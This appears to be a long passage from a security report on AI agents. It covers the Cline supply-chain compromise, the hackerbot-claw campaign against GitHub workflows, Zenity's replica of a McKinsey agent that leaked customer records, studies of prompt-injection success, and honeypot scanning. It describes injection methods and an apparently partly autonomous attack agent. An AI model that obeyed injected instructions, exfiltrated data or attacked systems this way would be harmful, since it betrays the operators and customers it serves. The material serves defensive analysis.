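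Khan told Bargury that the test repository had been public "until recently", so anyone could have read the test issues there from 2 January. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by following Khan's public activity.

The timing is weak evidence for this, since more than three weeks passed between the tests and the attack. The wording is stronger evidence, because the attacker's issue referred to a helper program with the same invented name as the one in Khan's tests, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the attacker may have noticed Cline's workflow first and then looked for other people's work on it. According to Bargury, the same account had tried a different attack the day before on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, so its owner was already looking for flawed workflows. Published research had also described the kind of mistake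 Cline made.

If Bargury is right, the attacker didn't have to work out the attack route from Cline's files, because Khan's tests contained a working version of the first step. Exploiting a demonstration like that takes much less skill than exploiting a configuration file.

Bargury is highly confident that the owner of this account also published the February release, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the npm key. Two other events are consistent with a theft around the end of January. Cline's release job failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested tampering, and Khan could see this because the job's records were public. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working keys for Cline.

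### The key that Cline did not revoke

The unauthorised release appeared eight days after the vulnerable workflow was removed. The attacker could still publish it because Cline had revoked the wrong npm key on 9 February. Cline's staff saw no active keys on npm's management page for the organisation, but that page did not list the exposed key.

Khan forwarded the anonymous email to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old key. Cline acknowledged the mistake only after the unauthorised release. grith dates the discovery of the mistake to 11 February, but this contradicts Cline's messages to Khan. Cline now checks that revoked keys no longer work, and has stopped using long-lived keys to publish on npm.

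### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The hackerbot-claw account appeared on GitHub on 20 February 2026. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5, with an index of 47 weakness patterns to look for. The account claimed to have scanned 47,391 repositories, according to SC Media.

Investigators have not confirmed that number, and passive reconnaissance of this kind would be difficult to check. The visible activity was much smaller. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes the attack on the software company Datadog, where all three work. In GitHub's record of the account, they found 16 pull requests (proposed code changes), two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

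Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, lists the features that the attacker was looking for:

- jobs that run with the project's own privileges when an outsider proposes a change
- jobs that execute code from the outsider's copy of the project
- commands that include unchecked text, such as the name of a file or branch
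- jobs that anyone can start

All four are visible in a workflow file. In three of the attacks, on projects run by Microsoft, Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the account started a job by typing a short command in a comment. Each project's workflow file contained the command and showed that the job did not check who typed it.

Maintainers can misread their own files. One of the targets was Trivy, a popular open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes a note in Trivy's workflow stating that outsiders' code was "never executed", although a later step executed it. According to Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* (2026), an automated scanner had flagged the flaw on 29 November 2025, three months before the attacks.

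### Which attacks succeeded

The most widely cited analysis, Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026), gives inconsistent totals for successful attacks on seven targets: "at least 4" in one place, at least six in another and five in a third. The evidence for each project explains most of the difference.

| Project | Did the attacker's code run? | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of software in the Go language | Yes | Theft of a token that could change the project |
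| Akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project | Yes | The job failed at a later step |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Yes, as Datadog confirmed | A harmless change on a new branch |
| Trivy | Yes, according to the job's records | Vandalism; the worst damage may have been another attacker's |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Probably; a step that should take milliseconds took over two and a half minutes | None |
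| RustPython, a version of Python | Partly; a command ran but could not decode the rest | None |
| Ambient Code's platform | No | None |

There are four confirmed cases, or five including Microsoft. Sharma's highest figure appears to include RustPython. Cohen confirms only three of six, leaving out RustPython and treating the Datadog attack as unconfirmed.

The attack also appears to have been only partly autonomous. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and made the main decisions, while a language model wrote and submitted the code. Cohen found signs of automation, such as a gap of only 11 seconds between copying a project and uploading the first change. But the attacker's profile also had a public workflow, and according to its records, someone had started it by hand 10 times out of 69. These manual starts fell into two daily windows that resembled a person's working hours.

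### Who damaged Trivy?

The worst damage was to Trivy. Someone deleted years of releases, replaced the repository with an empty one, and published a malicious editor extension that tried to make developers' AI agents collect the developers' credentials. Early reports, including Sharma's and Cohen's, blamed hackerbot-claw for all of this.

*Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026) gives dates from the maintainers' audit logs that make it doubtful that hackerbot-claw stole the token. Another account, MegaGame10418, attacked the same workflow just after midnight on 27 February. Someone was using the stolen token by noon, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request.

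The maintainers at first thought that the same person was behind both accounts. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026) reports that Aqua later found that hackerbot-claw's software and behaviour differed from those in the other events, and it rejects the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. That rejection may go too far. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* (2026) points out that Aqua's own service account created branches with the unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere. So hackerbot-claw probably got a Trivy token too, even if someone else deleted the releases.

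On 28 February, hackerbot-claw left a message in the repository claiming it had revoked the token to protect the project. About 20 hours later, someone used a stolen token to delete the releases. The claim was false unless the attackers had more than one token.

Aqua then made much the same mistake as Cline. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some that still worked. On 19 March an attacker used these to publish versions of Trivy that stole passwords and keys from the machines they ran on. This was far more serious than installing an unwanted copy of OpenClaw.

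### Attempts to mislead Claude

Most of hackerbot-claw's attacks exploited ordinary automation, but its attack on Ambient Code exploited a workflow that used Claude to review pull requests. The workflow had Claude read the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, but loaded the copy that came with the pull request, so an outsider could rewrite Claude's instructions.

The attacker replaced the file with instructions to alter the project's introductory page, save the change and post a false approval. Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, recognised the injection and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again with milder wording that looked like an ordinary review policy, and Claude refused again.

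As a second safeguard, the project limited Claude to a few commands for viewing pull requests and issues and posting comments, so it could not have changed any files even if it had obeyed. But it could have posted the false approval, which might have misled a maintainer in a hurry.

Datadog's main repository had an agent, much like Cline's, that used Claude to sort new issues. The attacker opened two issues there with hidden instructions. One told Claude to ignore a "plain text" warning, an analysis protocol and some team rules, which Hamsen and colleagues recognised as parts of their own system prompt. The attacker had therefore seen the agent's defensive instructions, presumably in the public repository, and wrote the injection to get round them. Claude ignored the hidden instructions in both issues.

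Two refusals are not enough to rely on. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. They also found that a successful attack would have gained the attacker very little, because the agent had no access to sensitive secrets and could not change the code.

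### Would hiding the files have stopped the attacks?

Cline would have had to move its agent to a private repository or another service to hide the workflow files, because GitHub reads them from the repository they apply to. Strangers would still have seen an automated reply under each new issue and could have guessed that a language model was reading their text.

An attacker without the files could still have tried a prompt injection and, if it worked, run code to explore the agent's machine. But finding the release job and the storage it shared would have taken more time and probably more attempts, which Cline might have noticed. Hiding the files would have made the attack harder, perhaps too hard for someone copying Khan's tests.

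Keeping the workflow file private would also have made it harder for Khan to find the flaw. Cline received Khan's warning almost four weeks before the suspicious issue appeared, but acted only after Khan made the warning public.

Hiding workflow files might have helped more against hackerbot-claw, which chose its targets by scanning public workflows. A project with hidden files would probably not have come up in the scan. Hiding them would not have protected the project from anyone who already knew its setup, such as a former contributor.

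Several changes to permissions would have stopped the Cline attack even with every file public. If the agent could only have read files and commented on issues, a successful injection might have produced an embarrassing comment, but it would not have run code on GitHub's machines. If the release job had not loaded files from shared storage, the attacker's code would have had no obvious way to reach the npm key. And if Cline had revoked the right key on 9 February, whoever held it could not have used it on 17 February.

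The attacker who targeted Datadog's scanner read the workflow file, found a flaw and ran code with permission to write to the repository. But Datadog's organisation-wide rules prevented direct changes to the main branch and to released versions, and stopped automated jobs from approving pull requests. The attacker managed only to add one harmless change on a separate branch, and Datadog fixed the workflow about 11 hours after the first pull request.

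Claude's refusal and Datadog's limits on permissions both held during the campaign, although Sharma concludes that the refusal was the only defence that did. The permission limits did not depend on a model recognising an attack. Robinson recommends such limits, along with checks on who can start a job, for both private and public repositories.

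## How much does knowing an agent's setup help an attacker?

The people behind the Cline attack and hackerbot-claw could read their targets' workflow files, but neither case shows how much the files helped. To measure that, researchers have to vary what an attacker knows and keep everything else the same. Few have done this, and their results range from no clear benefit to more than tripling the attacker's success rate.

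Knowing an agent's setup could help an attacker choose better targets. A thief would gain more from attacking the bicycle shop's agent, which has access to customer records, than from attacking a chatbot that only gives opening hours.

Knowing an agent's setup could reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Context* that the success of a prompt injection depends on the user's task and the system's rules as well as on its wording. For example, an email asking for details of a stock-market flotation may be legitimate if it comes from a colleague but an attack if it comes from anyone else. An attacker who knows which senders an agent trusts, and what task it will be doing when it reads the injected text, can tailor the text to fit.

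With enough detail, an attacker could build a copy of the agent and rehearse on it, where failed attempts alert nobody.

### The replica of McKinsey's agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox for client requests, looked up the clients' earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes how researchers watched the video and built a simplified replica with an open inbox, a file listing who handled each customer, and tools for searching customer records in Salesforce and sending email.

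The researchers sent the replica a prompt injection by email, and it replied with the name of the file. It answered a similar email with a list of its tools, including an internal Copilot Studio search tool that the researchers had not added. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, describes how the researchers then used these names to make the agent send the file's contents, and then dozens of customer records, to an outside address. Nobody had to click on or approve anything.

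Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. According to Sharbat, the fix seems to rely mainly on a filter that recognises prompt injections, so an attack worded differently might still get through.

Zenity attacked its own replica of McKinsey's agent and did not show that the attack would have worked on the original. McKinsey may have added filters, approval steps or instructions that do not appear in the video. Microsoft's fix suggests that the weakness was in Copilot Studio and not just in the replica, but operators can configure the same product very differently.

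The video showed what the agent did and roughly which tools it needed, which was enough to build a similar agent. But Zenity's account assumes the attacker has already found the inbox. The researchers also learned the names of the file and tools by questioning the replica, much as Akamai questioned public assistants. They do not report trying to steal the data without those names, so it is unclear how much the names helped.

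### When the number of attempts is limited

Suppose an attacker has 50 pretexts for a malicious email to the bicycle shop, such as a late parcel or a supplier's query. Two would work, but the attacker doesn't know which. The shop blocks the attacker after five failed emails.

Suppose two of 50 possible pretexts work and an attacker tries five at random. The chance of missing both is 45/50 × 44/49, or about 81%, so the chance of success is about 19%. If reconnaissance narrows the list to ten and keeps both working pretexts, the chance of missing both falls to 5/10 × 4/9, or about 22%, and the chance of success rises to about 78%.

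| Pretexts on the list | How many work | Chance of success in five tries | Average tries needed with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 19% | 17 |
| 10 | 2 | 78% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | Never succeeds |

In the last two rows, the attacker misreads the agent's configuration and discards a pretext that would have worked. Narrowing the list still helps the attacker if the shorter list keeps both working pretexts more than about a quarter of the time.

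An attacker with the full list and unlimited tries will succeed eventually, so good information only saves time. If the agent reads one of the attacker's emails every ten minutes, that information cuts the average wait from nearly three hours to under 40 minutes.

The numbers are invented, but the number of attempts also matters a great deal in real tests. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports attacks on seven agents across 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When attackers could make up to 64 attempts per task and revise the text in response to the agent, the success rate rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, not just the agent's answer, were harder and succeeded on only 8% of such tasks against Sonnet 5.

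In that experiment, the search continued until a checker confirmed success. Someone who emails the bicycle shop may get no reply and not know what went wrong. Knowing the agent's setup could partly make up for this lack of feedback.

Most individual attempts fail even when attackers can see a lot about the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models and could see the agent's full conversation. Of their more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, and success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competition had no comparison group of attackers with less information.

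### Knowing names

The earliest comparison is in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of prompt injection tests. A generic attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using the correct names of the user and the model raised the success rate only to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, using attacks designed to steal a bank customer's data. Knowing both names raised the success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%, and using a wrong name lowered it to 11.1%. They tested GPT-4o on a small set of banking tasks, so a few cases may account for the difference. These results suggest that knowing the names helps an attacker a little and that a wrong guess can make the attack less likely to succeed, but GPT-4o is now an old model and names are a minor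 part of an agent's setup.

### Knowing the system prompt

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference in *QueryIPI*. They built simulated versions of five coding agents from leaked system prompts and tool definitions, and ran them all on Claude 4 Sonnet. The attacker had already added a tool to the agent and wanted the tool's description to make the agent run a malicious command, whatever the user asked for. A language model repeatedly rewrote the description based on earlier results. The researchers varied whether this model could also see the agent's prompt.

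| Simulated agent | Success without the prompt | With a related public version | With the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

On average, a related version of the prompt was as useful to an attacker as the exact one, so a published prompt may still help attackers after the operator revises it. But the benefit varied widely between agents, and the attack on Cline usually worked even when the attacker had no version of the prompt.

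The 20% figure may understate what an attacker could do without the prompt, because Xie and colleagues designed their method to use one. They also tried an older, handwritten attack, which averaged 50% on the same simulated agents. But the people who wrote that attack had also obtained the agents' prompts, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker could do without them.

The attacker also needed a way to add a tool, and knowing the prompt did not provide one. These prompts came from widely used products, so an attacker could use one leaked prompt against many operators, while the prompt for a single company's support agent would help only against that company.

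A leaked prompt could also help attackers exploit real flaws. In their study of prompt leaks, Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf. Attackers could use what the prompt revealed about the agent's logic to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal files containing secrets. The example does not show whether an attacker would have failed without the prompt.

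### Knowing the task

In a test on newer models, a different kind of knowledge helped the attacker much less. Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, had agents do legal, financial and consulting work in shared workspaces with 115 to 328 files each. The attacker was a colleague who could add files but could not see everything the agent could. One comparison was between an attacker who knew three or four keywords from the user's request, such as the company's name and the type of analysis, and one who had to use generic file names and text.

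| Model | Attack succeeded, with keywords | Without | Agent read the planted text, with keywords | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 45% | 85% | 70% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 60% | 95% | 80% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so a five-point difference is a single run. Across the four models, agents read the planted text in 76 of 80 runs with keywords and 69 of 80 without. The attack succeeded in 42 runs with keywords and 38 without, or about 55% of the runs in which the agent read the text in each case. The keywords seem to have made agents more likely to read the text, but no more likely to obey it once they had read it.

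An attacker with much more information did worse. This attacker knew the user's full request and had watched the agent do the task once, then hid the injection in a file the agent had opened. The attack never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra and succeeded in 10% of runs against Gemini 3.6 Flash, compared with 50% and 75%, respectively, for the new files with relevant names. Agents read the hidden text in only 20% to 60% of runs, so watching one run was evidently a poor guide to what the agent would read in the next. Because the two attacks also used different methods, the results show that a good method can matter more than extra knowledge, but not that extra knowledge is harmful.

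Knowing the task may have helped attackers more when the user asked the agent to run a script that the attacker had secretly supplied. Across 12 models, scripts that replaced a tool made for the task succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 73% for generic scripts. The gap was wider for Opus 5, where the task-specific scripts succeeded in four of 15 runs and the generic ones in one of 30.

The keyword comparison did not include the most resistant models. Sonnet 5 never obeyed planted text in the main tests, so it is unknown whether better information would help an attacker against it.

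### Knowing the tools and the order of work

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied tool providers who want agents to choose their tool over its competitors. A program rewrote the provider's tool name and description, using information about every competing tool and a sample of users' requests. Five of the six models tested chose the tool less often with this tailored text than with a fixed advertising slogan added to the description, which required no such information. Only DeepSeek Chat chose the tailored version more often, in 82% of cases compared with 69%. The experiment concerned competition between tools, not theft, but it also showed that generic wording can beat a tailored attack.

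An attacker might gain more from knowing what an agent reads first. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an injection succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when it appeared in the result of the agent's first tool call, four when it appeared in the second result, and two when it appeared in the third. A workflow file might reveal the order of an agent's tool calls. However, the researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and they varied where the injection appeared, not what the attacker knew.

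### How well rehearsal carries over

Khan tested the Cline attack on a copy of the project but never on Cline's own systems. Xie and colleagues' best attacks succeeded in 87% of tests on simulated copies of coding agents and about 50% on the real products. They attribute the drop to the products' undisclosed defences and other differences from the copies. The older handwritten attack fell from 50% to 2%, so success on a copy can be a very poor predictor of success on the real product.

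An attacker who copied an operator's instructions but guessed the wrong model could lose most of the benefit of rehearsing. When Xie and colleagues kept the same simulated agents but replaced Claude with GPT-5, Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average success rate fell to 26%. The success rate against the Copilot copy fell from 85% to almost zero.

Attackers may be able to partly solve this problem by practising on a more resistant model. In the public competition, attacks that beat the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

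Laboratory tests provide much less evidence about how setup details help attackers choose targets, because researchers usually assign the target. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), for example, the attacker knows which agent is under test and can inspect its tools, though not its private instructions. Outside the laboratory, finding targets may be one of the main ways attackers benefit from public configuration, since hackerbot-claw found its victims by scanning workflow files. But nobody has measured how many more successful attacks such scanning produces.

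### When ordinary faults are enough

An attacker may not need to know anything about an agent if the software around it has a serious fault. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe how their company, Security Research Labs (SRLabs), reviewed a large organisation's public AI assistant. The assistant's web page contained the address of the server behind it, as many web pages do. The organisation had left that server in debug mode, a developer setting that shows detailed error information.

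The researchers found the administrator's username and password on an error page that required no login. The password was so common that they could probably have guessed it. With it, they could read every conversation and uploaded file, and change the agent's configuration. They also found working access tokens for the organisation's Microsoft accounts. One token let them look up employees' profiles in a directory with millions of accounts, which they confirmed with a sample query. They reported the problem, and the organisation has since fixed it.

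The SRLabs researchers never used prompt injection. Hiding the agent's instructions and tool list would not have stopped them, and neither would a model that refused every malicious request. The same was true of the open OpenClaw control panels. SRLabs sells security reviews and describes only one unnamed organisation, so its account doesn't show how common such faults are.

The agent did make the fault more damaging. Rehme and colleagues point out that AI assistants collect access to documents, calendars and identity systems to do their jobs, so one exposed server can open up many others. The error page also contained the full system prompt. The researchers note that this would have been useful for a prompt injection, but they already had the administrator's password.

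## Are attackers searching for these details?

Apart from the Cline and hackerbot-claw incidents, researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far. Server logs and decoy systems show that other people look for agents' configuration files and tool servers, even on machines that have never run an agent. Most seem to want keys or free use of someone else's AI model. There is much less evidence that they care how a particular operator has set up its agent.

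### What logs and honeypots can show

If a stranger requests a coding assistant's settings file from the bicycle shop's website, the server's log records the time, the sender's network address, the file's name and whether the server returned it. The address may lead only to a rented or hijacked machine, so the shop won't know who sent the request or why. The shop also can't tell whether the stranger tried a thousand other sites and found the file on one of them.

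A honeypot is a decoy system set up to be attacked. It has no ordinary users, so nearly every visitor is a scanner, a researcher or an attacker, and its owner can watch what they do inside. Visitors can take only what the honeypot contains, so one stocked with fake passwords will mostly record password thefts.

Both methods miss passive reconnaissance, such as reading the shop's configuration on GitHub.

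### Two weeks on a server with no agents

Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet. The host ran a WordPress site and a few other low-traffic sites, but no MCP server, coding assistant or AI model. It still received roughly 200 requests aimed at such systems.

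Some senders sent a correctly formed MCP opening message to see whether a server would answer. These messages came from 49 addresses, more than for any other kind of request in the logs. Other senders requested the settings and credential files of assistants such as Claude and Cursor, or tried to list the models on a local model server. For some credential files, they checked only whether the file existed, which saves time when checking many servers.

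Santander Pelaez gives no percentage for the AI-related share, but most of the scanning was of older kinds. The largest category was hundreds of requests for Spring Boot Actuator, a monitoring feature that can leak a web application's settings. There were also many requests to WordPress and many attempts to fetch files containing passwords.

Santander Pelaez concluded from the 49 addresses that this was a broad scan and not one researcher's project, but it could have been several researchers' projects. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes Bitsight sending the same valid opening message to find open servers, and Censys began its own MCP scans in April 2026, according to its *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026). Research is a poor explanation for the requests for credential files, because counting servers doesn't require passwords.

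An earlier diary for the same centre, *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026), recorded 52 requests for files belonging to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI software between 10 March and 13 April. They all came from one address, and no other source sent such requests to any of the sensors that report to the centre. This figure can't be compared directly with the 49 addresses seen by July, because Bruneau counted requests for files and those addresses were trying to reach MCP servers.

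### GreyNoise's 80,469 sessions

The security company GreyNoise saw far heavier traffic on its honeypots the previous winter, logging 80,469 sessions in the eleven days from 28 December 2025. The sessions tried more than 73 model endpoints, the connection points through which programs use particular AI models, and covered every major model family.

The sender was apparently looking for misconfigured proxies, servers that pass requests to a commercial model at the owner's expense. Most of the test messages were trivial, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. The sender could identify a working model from a reply without raising suspicion. In the messages GreyNoise lists, the sender never asked about an agent's tools or instructions.

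Two addresses sent all 80,469 sessions, an average of one every 12 seconds, so the total is a poor measure of how many attackers there are. GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit other software, involving more than 200 vulnerabilities. Similar probing continued into the spring. HoneyLabs' *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (2026) reports 3,861 requests in May for proxies to Anthropic's models, from the same hosting company that one of the two addresses had used. Hosting companies have many customers, so someone else may have sent these requests.

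GreyNoise's honeypots also recorded a separate campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, that tried to make servers contact outside machines. GreyNoise thought security researchers were probably responsible, because the senders confirmed their results with a standard testing service. Zenity Labs discusses the same findings in *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* and considers attackers more likely. Since two security companies disagree about this, an operator with only one server's logs is unlikely to be able to tell researchers from attackers.

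### Scanners disguised as AI crawlers

In August 2026, GreyNoise reported that scanners were posing as AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI models and search. A crawler sends its name with each request. Some sites allow requests with familiar names, but any program can use those names.

One group of scanners used the names of 13 crawlers from eight companies. Requests under six of these names, which belong to crawlers or services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, came from the same 824 IP addresses in almost equal numbers. None of the addresses was on the lists that the four companies publish for their real crawlers. The scanners using those six names also never requested the file that tells crawlers a site's rules, whereas Anthropic's real crawler requested that file more often than any other.

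Despite the AI names, this was ordinary hunting for secrets. The scanners searched for application passwords, cloud keys and private keys, which any website might expose, and the same scanning software made millions of such requests. GreyNoise could not see whether any real site had returned a file, and it doesn't say who was responsible.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes honeypots, or decoy systems, that served fake Amazon cloud keys and raised an alert when anyone used them. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys and within ten seconds was trying to use them to run Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. Over six days, machines using the same method took more than 50 sets. Every attempt to run a model failed because the keys had no permissions.

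These scanners also requested the settings of Claude, Cursor and Aider, in the same list as the cloud keys. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief wanted to resell the keys, use the models for free or find out what else each key gave access to. The thief may have been one person or several people using the same software. The stolen files contained cloud keys, so the experiment can't show what the thief would have done with an agent's instructions.

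### From scanning to attacks on tool servers

In autumn 2025, GreyNoise put several decoy MCP servers online, including one with a deliberately exposed key. Scanners found all of them within days, but nobody sent an attack designed for MCP.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with an open MCP decoy between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 used the protocol and 24 went on to attack it, 19 of them looking for credentials. Calls to the decoy's tools rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July.

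About 4% of the sources that used MCP to communicate with this decoy attacked it. At the same rate, about two of the 49 addresses in Santander Pelaez's logs would have attacked a real server. This estimate is rough at best, because some of the other visitors may have been listing servers to attack later.

The share of scanning aimed at MCP depends heavily on what the decoy looks like. Techzine reports that MCP reconnaissance made up 60% of attack traffic on one set of AI-related honeypots by the end of January 2026, but older kinds of scanning still dominated on Santander Pelaez's ordinary web server in July.

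### Attacks on real AI services

A cloud provider can sometimes see from its customers' systems whether attackers succeed against real operators, which honeypots can't show. In May 2026, Microsoft reported that attackers were abusing AI services that customers had put on the internet with weak logins or none. Its clearest case was Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines. One standard way of installing Mage AI made it public without a login and let any visitor run commands with almost full control of the cluster it ran on. Attackers exploited this before Mage AI changed the default.

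Microsoft also found that 15% of remote MCP servers gave strangers access to sensitive data or operations, such as HR systems and private code. It doesn't say how many of these servers attackers used. For two other products, kagent and AutoGen Studio, it describes what an attacker could do but doesn't report seeing an attack. It also doesn't explain how attackers found any of their targets, so it's unclear from the report whether published configuration helped them.

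In August, Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins. In one, the attackers took over a LiteLLM gateway, a server that connects an organisation's applications to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them. They copied the keys, read the gateway's database and used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. In another, the attackers altered RAGFlow, a program that lets models search documents, to send them each new model key that staff entered. The third target was Kestra, a workflow service. The attackers probably got past its login through a known flaw. They then ran their own workflow and searched neighbouring containers for secrets. The attackers didn't need a copy of the victim's configuration beforehand in any of the three cases.

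Attackers occasionally reveal their plans by accident. Some use open model servers to run AI agents, and if the server is a decoy, its owner can read the agent's work. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who accidentally sent a coding session through one of Zenity's decoys. The session is much better evidence of intent than a log entry because it revealed a scanner for finding public LiteLLM gateways, along with some of the scanner's results.

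On 19 October 2026, Sekoia described an attacker who stole credentials from a decoy Flowise server and then tried to use the server's agent to help plan attacks. Shadowserver found that more than 80 addresses running AI attack products had reached its honeypots between 9 and 23 November, although authorised security testers also use some of these products. An AI agent could read thousands of public configuration files far more cheaply than a person could, but Shadowserver doesn't report that any of these products did so.

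### Keys, products and individual operators

The table separates the kinds of search that headlines about "attacks on AI" tend to combine.

| What people look for | What they could gain | Evidence that attackers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys in ordinary application files | Direct access to other systems | Very strong; GreyNoise saw millions of requests |
| Coding assistants' settings and credential files | Keys, sometimes with instructions and tool settings | Strong, usually in the same lists as cloud keys |
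| Model servers and proxies | Free use of a model | Strong, though two addresses sent most of GreyNoise's winter traffic |
| MCP servers | A list of tools, and use of them if there is no login | Good, but mixed with research scans |
| One operator's instructions, permissions or schedule | Help with a tailored attack | Hackerbot-claw's choice of targets; very little in logs |

A sweep that HoneyLabs recorded on 18 May came closest to a search for configuration itself. In 45 minutes, one IP address requested Claude Code's instruction file and conversation history, as well as settings for OpenClaw and the coding agents from OpenAI and Google. Whoever ran it was probably still looking for secrets, because the sweep also requested cloud keys, login keys and records of typed commands, and Radware found that people leave credentials in instruction files.

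An attacker who wants only keys may still get the configuration. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* describes attacks in November 2026 through a flaw in Vite, a tool for building websites. The first came five days after the developers published a fix. The attackers' program searched the folders of several coding assistants and copied files whose names suggested credentials or MCP settings, starting with those most likely to contain credentials. If the program had reached a developer's machine at the bicycle shop, the attacker could have learned which tool servers the shop's agents use.

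Attackers study the products that agents run on. Pillar Security recorded attempts to control OpenClaw through its gateway and found that every function the attackers tried existed in the public source code. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, intruders on decoy LiteLLM servers knew the program well enough to search memory for its master key, which was not in any file. This knowledge works against every copy of a product, which may be why attackers who scan the whole internet focus on products.

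Some attackers skip reconnaissance of the agent. Wiz saw them send prompt injections to agents without knowing whether the agents could run commands. The injected command made the agent's machine contact a server that the attackers controlled, so they could tell when an attempt had worked. Wiz did not capture the wording of the prompts and inferred the method from what the machines did.

None of these experiments tested whether publishing an agent's configuration attracts attackers. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) points out this gap in GreyNoise's first MCP test, which included no decoys with code on GitHub. A researcher could run identical decoys, publish the configuration of half of them and compare the attacks. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) offers a fake MCP settings file that would suit this test, because it raises an alert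 when someone connects to the server it names. The alert can also be delayed until the visitor calls one of the server's tools, which would exclude people who only wanted to see the list of tools.

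## Is secrecy about agents worth its cost?

Most attackers seem to want keys, and few appear to study any one operator's agent, so an operator may gain little by hiding the rest of its configuration. Hiding it also shuts out the researchers, customers and other operators who read the same files. Cryptographers settled a similar question in favour of openness long ago, but their answer fits agents less well than ciphers.

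### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. According to the second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. One practical reason is that an army can't keep a design secret for long once thousands of people use it. Replacing the design is slow and expensive, whereas two correspondents can easily change a key. It makes sense to rely on secrecy only for things that are easy to change.

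An agent's passwords and tokens fit the principle exactly, but its instructions don't. Someone who knows the full design of a good modern cipher with a 128-bit key still has to find the right key among about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the design offers no useful shortcut. A prompt injection, by contrast, can use any wording that the model obeys, and nobody knows how many such wordings exist. Reading the agent's design may also make such a wording easier to find, as it did when Xie and colleagues gave their attack program the prompts of simulated coding agents.

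Some instructions are part of the design but also work as passwords. Suppose the bicycle shop's system prompt lets the agent exceed the refund limit if an email says that Dana agreed to it by phone. Anyone who reads that line knows what to write to get a larger refund. The shop is unlikely to change the line regularly because it doesn't look like a password.

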